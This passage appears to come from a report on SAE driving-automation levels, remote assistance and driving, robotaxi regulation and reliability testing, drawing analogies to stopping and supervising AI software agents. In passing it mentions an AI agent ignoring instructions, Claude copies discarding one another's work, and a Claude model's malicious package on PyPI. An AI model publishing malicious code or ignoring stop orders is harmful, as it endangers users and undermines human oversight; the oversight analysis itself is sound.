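Whether a software agent stops safely depends on the state of everything it was changing. Ending the agent's program is easy, but it is like switching off a car's engine without parking the car first.

Suppose a concert is cancelled and an agent has to refund ten customers 40 dollars each. For each customer, it tells a payment company to send the money, then marks the order as refunded in the ticket shop's database. An employee, worried that the customer list is wrong, presses stop after the agent has finished five refunds and sent the sixth payment, but before it has marked the sixth order as refunded.

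| Way of stopping | Money sent | Refunds recorded | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze immediately | $240 | $200 | Anyone who restarts the job from the records pays the sixth customer twice |
| Finish the current refund | $240 | $240 | The agent acts once more after the order to stop |
| Roll the database back to the start | $240 | $0 | A restart pays all six customers twice |
| Compensate by reversing all six payments | $0, if every reversal works | $0 | Some customers may have been owed the money after all |

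Rolling back leaves the worst mismatch here, though it sounds the most thorough, because it removes a payment from the database without reversing it at the bank. Compensation corrects the money with new actions that offset the old ones. These can also fail or be wrong, and each customer still sees a puzzling pair of entries on a bank statement.

Finishing the sixth refund is the best choice here because it takes only one database entry. A person can then check the list and decide whether to reverse anything. But if the payment company never confirmed the sixth payment, the agent doesn't know whether the money left, and marking the order as refunded could make the records false. Doing so would repeat the Cruise car's mistake of completing a standard maneuver without knowing what had just happened. The agent should instead freeze, ask the payment company for the status and, if there is no answer,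 report the payment's status as unknown.

Freezing can also cause problems. A database often locks the records a program is changing, and other programs have to wait until it finishes. If the agent freezes while holding a lock, the shop's box office may be unable to update those orders. This is the software version of the Waymo problem. The usual remedy is a time limit, after which the database cancels the unfinished change and releases the lock.

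### Tools that make a stop safe

The options in the table exist only if a developer has prepared for them.

A *transaction* groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. If the agent stops halfway through, the database discards the partial work. A transaction covers only what the database controls, so it can keep an order and the shop's accounts consistent with each other but can't reverse a payment. Some databases also make each change to their own structure permanent as soon as it runs. If an agent stops at step 6 of 10 in a migration, which moves data into a new structure, the database may be unable to undo the five completed steps automatically.

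A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which work can resume or to which it can return. For the refunds, a log is enough if the agent writes an entry before and after each payment. If the log contains "about to pay customer six" but no matching "paid", a person knows to check that payment. For files, a checkpoint can be a saved copy of the whole folder, but restoring it can erase the unfinished work of anyone else using the folder, much as copies of Claude discarded one another's changes in the Bun port. Giving each agent its own copy avoids this.

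*Repeatable operations* have the same effect whether they run once or several times. The agent can attach a unique reference to each refund, and a payment company that supports such references will pay only once for each, even if it receives the same one again. This removes the double-payment risk from the first and third rows of the table. It probably takes the least effort of these protections, because someone can run the job again after an unclear stop.

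To prepare for compensation, the developer pairs each step with an action that offsets it, such as cancelling a reservation. Database engineers call a sequence of such pairs a saga. Writing the pairs beforehand also shows which steps have no offsetting action.

*Expiring credentials* are logins that stop working after a set time, such as 15 minutes, unless another system renews them. They cut off access even if the agent has crashed or is ignoring instructions, so they are the closest equivalent to a car's failure mitigation strategy, though just as crude. If a login expires after the agent pays a refund but before it records the payment in the database, the refund is left half done. Expiring credentials should therefore back up an orderly stop, not replace it.

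### What a stopped agent has to satisfy

An agent's stop is comparable to a minimal risk condition when it meets three conditions.

- **No half-done change.** The agent has completed, undone or offset every step it began. If it can't tell which, it lists that step as unknown and blocks a restart until someone has checked it.
- **No running side process.** The agent may have started other programs, scheduled a job for midnight, queued emails or handed work to other agents. All of these have to stop too, and the agent has to release any locks. Ending only the main program could leave the refunds running.
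- **A person knows the state.** Someone with the authority to act receives a list of what is finished, what is unknown and what remains. At Cruise, the information existed within seconds and took hours to reach the people who were deciding what to do. A log that nobody opens doesn't meet this condition.

The stop command also has to work. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, the command it used failed. Developers should test the stop command before the job starts and at awkward moments during it, such as between making a payment and recording it.

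Some tasks have no safe stop after a certain point. An agent can't unsend an email to a journalist or restore a file that has no backup. Removing Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI would not have removed it from systems that had already installed it. The last safe stop in such a task is just before the irreversible step, so developers should require approval there.

Other tasks have no safe stop at any point, because the situation changes while the agent does nothing. An agent defending a network during an attack, or balancing the load on a company's servers, can meet all three conditions and still cause an outage by stopping. It needs a person on duty or a simpler program that can take over and keep the service running. If neither exists, the agent shouldn't have the task.

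## Remote helpers and remote drivers

Driverless car services keep staff in distant control rooms. A car's automation level can depend on whether those staff advise it or drive it.

SAE International defines a remote assistant as someone who only advises the car, and a remote driver as someone who performs at least part of the driving task. Remote driving does not count as automation. A remote driver can also overrule the system.

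"Remote" here means away from the ordinary controls. Someone who sits in the back seat of a car and parks it with a key fob is a remote driver. Influencing a car isn't the same as driving it, so a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign isn't a remote driver.

### Four cases from J3016

| Situation | What the distant person does | Role | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
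| A car can't get past unannounced roadworks | Sends a new path, which the car follows by itself | Remote assistant | 4 |
| A car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over | Sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed | Remote assistant | 4 |
| A campus delivery vehicle has broken down and parked itself at the roadside | Drives it back to its yard | Remote driver | 4 |
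| A car meets a crash scene where emergency crews are rerouting traffic | Stands by, receives a request to intervene and drives the car past | Remote fallback-ready user, then remote driver | 3 |

A remote assistant who tells the car that the object ahead is an empty bag is doing part of the driving task, since recognizing objects is part of OEDR. SAE still counts this as advice because the car has already stopped, nobody has to react in a split second, and the car does the driving afterwards. The line between advising and driving therefore depends on timing and authority as well as on the kind of work.

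In the breakdown case, a person drives but the vehicle remains Level 4, because it had already reached a minimal risk condition without help. At the crash scene, the design relies on a person for fallback, so the feature is Level 3 even if that person sits idle for weeks. The person must also notice obvious failures such as a burst tire, which is presumably harder from a desk than from inside the vehicle, where they can feel it lurch.

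Barbara Wendling described to SAE International a case that is harder to classify. A driverless car has to cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. She said the car is Level 4 if a person in the operations center sends instructions and the car carries them out, but Level 3 if the person steers it past with a joystick.

But a car that can wait safely behind a double-parked vehicle doesn't need a remote driver for fallback, and J3016 lets people temporarily drive vehicles built for driverless use. One test is whether the maneuver is part of the job the feature is meant to do. Double-parked vehicles are an ordinary part of city driving, so a city feature that regularly needs a person with a joystick to pass them isn't performing the whole driving task. A tow back to the yard after a breakdown is outside that job.

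### What companies told the Senate

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Six of the seven companies replied that their staff don't drive the vehicles. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request, Aurora's driverless trucks make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. This is the behavior that matters most for a Level 4 claim.

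Waymo made a similar claim in its reply. Its cars contact an assistant when a situation is ambiguous, keep driving or waiting in the meantime, and may reject the advice. They resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. If the connection fails, they can find a place to pull over. By Waymo's account, its assistants fit SAE's definition and its cars are Level 4.

Waymo also disclosed a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

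This account comes from Waymo itself, although the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the program in 2025 and examined whether the work was assistance or remote driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed that it follows industry best practice.

A car's ability to reject remote advice offers limited protection when that advice is wrong. The car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question its own software couldn't resolve. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

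The car also has to notice that it needs help, because a remote assistant who waits for requests can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't recognize. J3016's roadworks example starts with a car that recognizes it can't proceed. But Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November 2026.

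### How often Cruise's cars needed help

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff step in. Cruise disclosed more in 2023. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average, and the company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles and the assistants didn't steer.

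How often cars get remote help shows how much a service depends on people, and Markey's staff argue that frequent help undermines companies' claims about autonomy. But the frequency doesn't determine the SAE level. A car that gets remote advice every mile can be Level 4 if it always drives itself and can always stop safely, while one that needs a person to perform its fallback even once a month is Level 3. Cruise's figures were therefore compatible with Level 4, though they fit poorly with the popular idea of a car that needs no human help.

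### Tesla's monitors and remote operators

Tesla was the exception among the seven. It told Markey that its remote operators may take direct control as a last resort. They take over when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at up to 10 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while remote operators were driving.

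| Date | Why the car needed help | What the remote operator hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | It wouldn't move forward | A metal fence, at 8 mph |
| January 2026 | The safety monitor in the car wanted help with navigation | A construction barricade, at 9 mph |
| May 2026 | It had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump, at 2 mph |

In its report on the third crash, Tesla called the person a "remote assistance operator" but entered the type of driver as "Remote". By SAE's definitions, this was remote driving, despite the job title. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover crashes. Calculating the risk of remote interventions also requires the number that ended without one.

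The first two cars also had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a monitor supervises it, but miles driven with a monitor are weak evidence that the car can drive without one.

If a Tesla always stops safely by itself and a remote operator only retrieves it afterwards, this resembles SAE's broken-down delivery vehicle, and Level 4 is plausible. However, Tesla says remote driving lets it promptly move a car that "may be in a compromising position". If the car stops in dangerous places and depends on a person to drive it out, it hasn't reached a minimal risk condition, and Level 3 fits better.

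### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has N vehicles on the road, and each asks for help once every T minutes and occupies a helper for s minutes. The average number of busy helpers is:

busy helpers = N × s / T

If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every 25 minutes, an average of 1,000 × 1 / 25 = 40 cars need help at any moment. This rate is close to the upper end of Cruise's figures, since each car needs help 4% of the time and, at an average speed of 12 mph, once every five miles.

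The company needs more than 40 people on duty because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests from the cars are independent of one another, between about 27 and 53 helpers will usually be busy at once. With a staff of 60, which is within Cruise's ratio, a car would rarely have to wait.

The calculation changes when many cars have the same problem. Suppose the traffic lights fail in one part of the city, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025. Now 400 of the cars need a minute of help after every two minutes of driving, so T is three minutes for them.

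| Situation | Calculation | Helpers needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 × 1 / 25 | 40 |
| 400 cars among dark traffic lights | (400 × 1 / 3) + (600 × 1 / 25) | 157 |

The company still has 60 helpers. If 24 of them look after the other 600 cars, 36 remain for the 400 in trouble, and they can answer 36 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer about once every 11 minutes (400 / 36). In that time it drives for two minutes, receives help for one and waits for eight, possibly in the middle of a junction.

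A company can't hire 97 trained people during a blackout, so it has to change the other numbers. Zoox told Markey in its reply that it monitors how busy its helpers are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which lowers N. It can also bring in more helpers or transfer sessions to another center. Better software can make requests less frequent, which raises T, though an average from ordinary days is a poor guide to T in an emergency.

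The formula can also test a company's claim. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Even if all 70 were constantly busy, they could attend to each vehicle for an average of only 2.3% of the day, or about 34 minutes, so they can't be driving the whole fleet. The ratio supports Waymo's account but doesn't prove it, because assistants could still drive some vehicles occasionally.

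### Three people behind a software agent

The same line gives clear answers for some agents, such as the one that books business trips.

| What the person does | Closest driving role | Who does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent, when it asks, that "Portland" means the one in Maine | Remote assistant | The agent |
| Approves every search, form entry and payment before it takes effect | Driver supervising a Level 2 feature | The agent and the person together |
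| Reads the request in a back office and books the trip by hand | Remote driver | The person |

The second row resembles Level 2 parking by key fob, where the person holding the button counts as a driver because they watch for obstacles throughout. Someone who has to check every step of a booking is likewise part of the booking process. Giving a single approval before the agent pays is a smaller role, closer to occasional assistance.

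In the third row there is no automation of the booking at all, however much the product looks like an agent to the customer.

### Human work sold as AI

In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers, mostly overseas, completed the purchases by hand. If the allegation is right, Nate's workers were equivalent to remote drivers.

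Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, is a more mixed case because its software did some of the work and people completed it. This is closer to Level 2 with the driver out of sight. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors by saying that its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders required human intervention.

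How open a company is about its remote workers doesn't determine what those workers do. Markey's staff say that the public knew little about robotaxi companies' remote assistants, yet most of those assistants appear only to give advice. A company could also be open about employing people who do the whole job. Customers need to know what the people do and how often they do it, and they can seldom learn this from a product name.

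### When approving becomes choosing

A useful test for both cars and agents is what happens if the remote person stops responding. A Level 4 car carries on or stops safely. An agent waiting to hear which Portland the traveler means can still check the calendar and leave the booking in good order. Nate's app, as prosecutors describe it, would have bought nothing without its remote workers.

The test works less well for approvals, because an agent that needs permission will stop whether the person's role is large or small, so it matters who chooses the action. Motional's reply describes a car that stops and sends a proposed plan to a person, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. May Mobility's staff can approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior. In both cases the car checks that the maneuver is safe and performs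 it, so SAE would call this assistance, even though the person may have made the most difficult decision.

With an agent, the decision left to a human can be nearly the whole job. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refund claims. If the agent recommends a decision with reasons and an employee checks it, the agent is doing most of the work. But if the agent only shows the employee each claim with two buttons, "refund" and "refuse", the employee is deciding the claims and the agent is doing the paperwork. The company could advertise either version as "AI with human approval".

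In driving, response time helps distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver must react in real time, and research cited by Markey's staff suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, while a remote assistant can take several seconds to answer. Response time is less useful for classifying help given to AI agents, because most of their tasks can wait. A person could make every decision in a booking by answering an agent's questions one at a time, and each answer would still look like advice.

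Developers could therefore record how often a person's input changes what the agent does, and how often the agent had already made a recommendation. Markey asked companies for a similar figure, the share of remote sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, but none published it. A high acceptance rate would be as ambiguous here as it is for Claude Code's permission prompts.

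## Who decides the level: the maker's word and outside tests

Senator Markey had to rely largely on the companies' accounts of what their remote staff do. SAE J3016 levels also depend on the maker's account. Under section 8.2, they are "assigned, rather than measured", and express what the manufacturer designed the finished feature to do.

SAE International argues that nobody can write a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level. An observer could watch a car for a year without learning whether its design relies on a person when the brakes fail, because the brakes might never fail. The manufacturer knows this from designing and testing the feature. SAE also wants people to know from the level which role to expect, and they couldn't if the level changed whenever the car made a mistake.

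The same rule applies to prototypes. A prototype keeps its intended level even while a test driver supervises it, because the supervision is part of the test, not the intended product.

Relying on the maker's stated intentions works well enough for a buyer reading an owner's manual, but less well for a regulator. A company may have reasons to misstate its intentions, and J3016 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking them.

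### The Level 2 loophole

EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) explains that California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. A company that tests such vehicles needs a permit and must file reports, but neither duty applies to Level 2 features. Claims Journal (2022) noted that if California deemed Tesla's cars autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control.

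Philip Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole" on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2021). He argues that companies use the Level 2 label to put self-driving prototypes on public roads without oversight, and he proposes regulating test vehicles through a separate standard, SAE J3018. In another post, he writes that a company is either deploying a Level 2 feature or testing a Level 4 one, not both.

### What Tesla told California

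Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta is the best-known case. In November 2020, Tesla wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the software couldn't recognize or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes at length a December letter about City Streets, the part of the package that drives through intersections and ordinary streets. In it, Tesla said it expected no change that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system", so the final release would still be Level 2. Tesla also promised to get any required permits before releasing features at Level 3 or above.

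The department asked Tesla more questions in a call on 9 March 2021. Its memo, in California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), records 824 vehicles in the pilot, with 753 employees and 71 non-employees taking part. A Tesla representative, CJ Moore, said Elon Musk's prediction of Level 5 by the end of the year didn't match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. Moore said that reaching a higher level would require roughly one or two million miles per driver interaction.

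J3016 assigns levels by the maker's design intent, not by performance. A company can use the distance between interventions to judge when it might safely remove the driver, but it may have intended to remove the driver all along.

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman made this argument in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021) by comparing Tesla's product description with the definition of Level 4. Tesla had written that the system was "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat. They took this to cover the whole driving task and the fallback, and took the word "designed" as a statement of intent.

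If they are right, the customers weren't legal testers. California allowed only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to test, and designees drive the manufacturer's cars, not their own, so Tesla would have needed a deployment permit.

Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, distinguishes a system's "functional" level, which describes what the developer assumes it can do now, from its "aspirational" level, which describes what the developer hopes it will do. He agreed that FSD was functionally Level 2 but argued that Tesla was testing a system meant to reach a higher level. He also noted that California's regulations cited an older version of J3016 that lacked the sentence about supervised test vehicles.

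SAE levels apply to features, and Tesla told the California DMV that City Streets would stay at Level 2 even when finished. Any autonomous feature would come later, so by Tesla's account nobody was testing one yet. That argument is reasonable, but the product description promised buyers more than a Level 2 feature, and the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) calls the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading.

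The JURIST essay is less convincing on the wording of Tesla's letters. Widen and Koopman found no unambiguous statement that the beta was at Level 2, but a letter from the California DMV of 21 April 2021 records Tesla reiterating that City Streets was "currently" a Level 2 feature.

### How California responded

In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (2021), state senator Lena Gonzalez asked the California DMV whether the trials endangered the public. Its director replied in January 2022 that the rules did not cover the feature because it required a human operator, but said the department would "revisit" that position. Four months later it had announced no result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022).

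Officials had defended their position by citing technical work by researchers at UC Berkeley. One of them, Steven Shladover, told the newspaper that this work had concerned what automated systems could do. He thought Tesla had made clear that it intended to build autonomous driving. The department had therefore used advice about capability to settle a classification that depends on intent under J3016.

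The California DMV later extended its definition of "autonomous vehicle" to include one "designed with the goal of" driving without human monitoring, even if it can't yet do so (*Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). Having a person monitor a test vehicle doesn't change its classification. The department may use any relevant information to decide whether a feature is Level 3 or above, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* gives demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources as examples. Inside Global Tech dates the final rules to 28 April 2026.

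The regulator can now reject the level a maker claims, but Tesla has so far kept the Level 2 label. In a February filing about its California ride service, Tesla (2026) cited J3016 to argue that the driver, not the passenger, decides when to switch on a Level 2 feature. According to EVXL, the state's utilities regulator confirmed in March that the service ran on the kind of permit a limousine company holds, with no autonomous vehicle reporting. In August, TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) still described FSD as Level 2.

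### How many trials a reliability claim needs

A regulator that doubts a company's word could test the system and count failures. If a system fails with probability r on each trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, n must be so large that a system failing at rate r would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run:

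(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is about −r when r is small.

| Claim | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| An agent makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
| A car needs fewer than one intervention per million miles | 3 million miles |
| A car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers in 2013 | 275 million miles |

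The last figure matches an estimate in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A fleet of 3,000, the size Waymo reported in 2026, would take about five months at the same pace. The test is therefore far more practical than in 2016. However, a test that allows for one death needs about 435 million miles, and new software that drives differently weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

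By March 2021, participants in Tesla's pilot had driven about 153,000 miles, far short of the second figure. Even if nobody had intervened, those miles would have shown only that interventions happened less than once per 51,000 miles.

Someone has to check the agent's result on each of the 3,000 tasks, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes per task. Good agents will also often fail the test. An agent that makes one serious error in 2,000 tasks is twice as reliable as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without an error. At one error in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A test designed to allow one error needs about 4,700 tasks.

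The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing an agent on thousands of domestic flight bookings provides little evidence of how it would handle a trip that needs a visa.

Passing such a test would show that a car is reliable, but not what level it is. A car that goes three million miles without an intervention is still Level 2 if it is designed for someone to watch the road. Tests can disprove some claims with much less effort. If a supposed Level 4 car has no way to stop safely without human help, it isn't Level 4, even if the maker says it is.

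### What outside raters check

Outside raters can check something more modest, which is how well a Level 2 system keeps the driver doing a Level 2 driver's job. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, rates the safeguards in partial automation. To earn a good rating, a system should:

- monitor both where the driver is looking and what the driver's hands are doing;
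- make its alerts more insistent and, if the driver ignores them, slow the car and call for help;
- leave decisions such as changing lanes to the driver;
- let the driver steer without switching lane centering off;
- refuse to work if the driver's seat belt is unfastened or emergency braking is off.

In its first round of ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal, 11 poor and none good. Super Cruise was marginal despite its driver-facing camera, and Tesla's Autopilot and FSD beta were poor. These ratings don't measure how well the cars drive.

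Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, includes driving performance when it grades assisted driving. Under the method it introduced in 2020, a car gets up to 100 points for the assistance it provides and up to 100 for keeping the driver engaged, but only the lower score counts. Euro NCAP then adds up to 100 points for how well the car copes with emergencies, such as an unresponsive driver.

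Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for driver engagement and 95 for the emergency part. Its total of 131 (36 + 95) earned a "Moderate" grade. Better steering couldn't have raised that total, because only the lower of the assistance and driver engagement scores counted. This is a sensible way to grade a feature that needs constant supervision.

### Inspecting an agent's code

Outsiders have less evidence for judging software agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 agents. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer can't tell whether they did.

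In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried scoring five attributes of an application from its source code, which doesn't require the developer to publish test results. They developed the method for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Any action that code can perform |
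| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container, which separates the agent from the machine it runs on | The internet and the machine itself |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | A fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on interactions | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
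| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the scoring depends on particular settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Eight got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven got it for human involvement.

Inspecting an agent's code costs little and can't cause the harm that running the agent might. It can also reveal choices that a product description leaves out. For example, AutoGen runs code inside a container by default, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode that setting.

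The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but kappa was only 0.30 for actions. This is a serious weakness because what an agent can do largely determines how much harm it can cause. Developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do.

The score for human involvement can be misleading too. One agent may consult the user while directing other agents that never do. Even when the setting is "always", an agent may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

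Code inspection requires access to an agent's code, which many commercial developers don't give, and it can't show how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations. But it comes closer than a performance test to J3016's idea of a level, because the settings show the role that the developer built in for the user. An inspector can check that role without relying on the developer's claims.

### Intended role, observed role and reliability

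A company that calls its product "supervised" could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence. The table applies the claims to FSD and to an agent that proposes refunds for an employee to approve.

| Claim | FSD | Refund agent | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design gives a person this role | The driver should watch the road throughout | The employee should check every refund | Manuals, code, development plans |
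| People perform the role in practice | Drivers do watch the road | The employee reads each claim before approving it | Driver cameras, records of approvals and changes |
| The role is performed reliably enough | Drivers catch the car's mistakes in time | Few wrong refunds get through | Failure counts over enough trials |

Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. TechSpot reports that some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips. This shows that they rely on it heavily, but not whether they watch the road or how often they have to correct it.

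A good overall result can also hide whether the agent or the employee is preventing errors. Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake in one claim in 100 and the employee catches nine mistakes out of ten. One wrong refund in 1,000 gets through. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 claims gives the same result with an employee who approves everything unread. A test on 3,000 refunds can't distinguish the two arrangements if it counts only the wrong refunds that get through.

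The company could check the employee separately by adding deliberately wrong claims to the queue and blocking payment on them. If the employee catches about 30 in a row (3 / 0.1), the same formula gives 95% confidence that their miss rate is below one in ten.

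## How laws took up the levels, and where they left them out

Regulators argue about a feature's level because legal duties, such as getting a permit or reporting a crash, depend on it. SAE International calls the use of J3016 "entirely voluntary" and leaves users to judge whether the document suits their purpose, but lawmakers have used its levels to decide whom a rule covers.

### US federal rules

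In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in place of the 0-to-4 scale that its safety agency, NHTSA, had published in 2013. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers had to determine the level of their own test and production vehicles, and NHTSA would review their choice and advise them if it disagreed. The policy was only guidance, so a wrong level had few direct consequences.

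NHTSA attached a legal duty to the levels in June 2021, when it ordered 108 companies to report crashes. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) shows that the order distinguished Level 2 from Levels 3 to 5. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued on 24 April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025, and requires reporting for three years from the date of issue. The order covers crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

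| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | The same monthly report, if no other vehicle was involved or the car struck a vehicle or object |

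Suppose a car bumps a parked van, causing $3,000 of damage but leaving both vehicles drivable. The company has to report the crash if the engaged feature is Level 4, but not if it is Level 2. If the van is towed away, the company has to report the Level 4 crash within five days, but still doesn't have to report the Level 2 crash. The raw totals can't show which kind of system is safer, because many minor crashes are counted only for Level 4. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

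NHTSA's order defines each level as "coterminous" with the April 2021 edition of J3016, then adds plainer descriptions that don't always match it. The order describes a Level 5 system as one that can do all the driving "in all circumstances", whereas SAE lets a Level 5 car stop in conditions a typical driver couldn't handle. This matters little while no Level 5 car exists. But the order also stays tied to the 2021 edition until NHTSA amends it, even if SAE changes the boundary between two levels in its next revision.

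Companies have had trouble applying the definitions. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others reported automated driving systems as Level 2. Self-interest can't explain all of these mistakes, since the first kind put a company under the stricter rules.

The public can't always see the operating limits either. The consumer group Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies may ask to keep confidential the feature's version, the account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD). A reader may therefore learn that a Level 4 car crashed but not whether it was somewhere its maker had designed it to drive.

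### California's older definition

A 2012 California statute, passed before J3016 existed, defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later tied its regulations to SAE Levels 3 to 5.

The statute therefore depends on what a system can do, while an SAE level depends on what the system is intended to do. This mismatch contributed to the dispute over Tesla's beta software, and the DMV's 2026 definition reduces it by taking the design goal into account.

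The 2012 statute also defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. This did little to help police when an empty car ran a red light, because an ordinary traffic ticket goes to a driver. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

### China's two standards

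China's national classification, GB/T 40429-2021, has been in force since March 2022. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. It has six levels, most of which closely follow SAE's.

The main difference is at Level 0, which SAE calls "no driving automation" and China calls "emergency assistance". The Chinese Level 0 covers features that monitor the road and warn the driver or intervene briefly, such as lane departure warning and automatic emergency braking. Ordinary cruise control, which is Level 0 under J3016, is not on the Chinese scale. The difference has little legal effect because the main duties start at Level 3.

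A mandatory safety standard followed in August 2026. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. A Level 3 vehicle must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over.

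The Chinese standard excludes automated parking, although driverless valet parking is a Level 4 feature in J3016. Regulators used the levels to set the standard's general scope, then made an exception for a feature whose level didn't reflect the conditions it works in.

Shenzhen's local rules of 2022 assign liability to the driver if there is one. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager is liable, and can seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

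### Germany and Britain name the people

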